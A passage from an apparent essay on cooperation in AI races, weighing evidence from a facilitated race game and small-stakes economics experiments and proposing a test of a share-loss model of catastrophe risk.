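The game includes a shared and permanent catastrophe, though players lose only within the story. Several teams often complete the most advanced AI on the final turn. Each rolls dice to see whether its system is safe, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending for everyone. Each additional team in the race therefore increases the risk, as in the share-loss model with independent losses.

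The sessions are much weaker evidence than the experiments. The three facilitators who supplied the observations helped to design the game, decided how players' actions turned out and co-wrote the paper. They filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Because they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, the frequency of races partly reflects that choice. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge their influence on the results. The sessions are more useful for showing how an agreement might fail than for estimating how often it would.

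### What small payments can show

Experiments with small payments can be informative because the thresholds in the theory stay the same when every payoff is multiplied by the same number. If people miss a shared target when the choice is between €20 and an average of €4, larger stakes will not necessarily make them trust one another. Games with small payments can also reveal habits that the theory leaves out, such as copying a rival or trying to guess the last round.

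However, mistakes in these games cost players little money. In the race experiment, two players who switched from always unsafe to always safe at a maximum risk of 90 per cent would each gain about £1.04 on average. In the experiment by Duffy and colleagues, students who defected immediately when the chance of another round was 0.7 gave up 60 points, worth 60 cents, but they were paid for only one in four of the games at each probability, so the expected cost was 15 cents. People deciding whether to risk a catastrophe would have far more reason to think carefully and take advice.

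The payments also limit how bad the worst outcome can be, because experimenters can take back a player's winnings but don't put him in debt. A setback in the race takes away roughly what the winner gained, whereas people who argue for restraint in AI often assume that catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. Someone who accepts a 50 per cent risk of losing £2 may refuse a 1 per cent risk of extinction, but he may also be less willing to share control of a decisive technology than to share a £2 prize. It is therefore unclear from small experiments whether real stakes would make people more or less cooperative.

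The risks also differ. The experiments use chances of disaster between 10 and 90 per cent, while the firms' decisions in Fudenberg and Koh's worked case depend on hazards of 5 to 10 per cent a year. Most of the players decide individually and on their own behalf, and their failure harms no bystanders. Milinski and colleagues' game had a small effect on the outside world, because successful groups' money paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) gives the same game to language models, which removes even the personal stake. It checks whether the models know the rules, including the probability of disaster, but a model can know that its payoff would be zero without having anything to lose.

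A small-stakes experiment could still test the share-loss model directly by letting defection reduce the chance of another round for both players. Suppose the payoffs are 15, 13, 11 and 10, and the chance of another round is 90 per cent if both cooperate and 81 per cent if one defects. If both defect, the chance would stay at 81 per cent in one treatment and fall to about 73 per cent in the other. In theory, two defectors should keep defecting in the first treatment, because one player stopping alone would not raise the chance of another round, but each should want to stop in the second, because it would. If players kept defecting equally often in both treatments, they would be responding to the rival's defection and ignoring the further loss they could still prevent.
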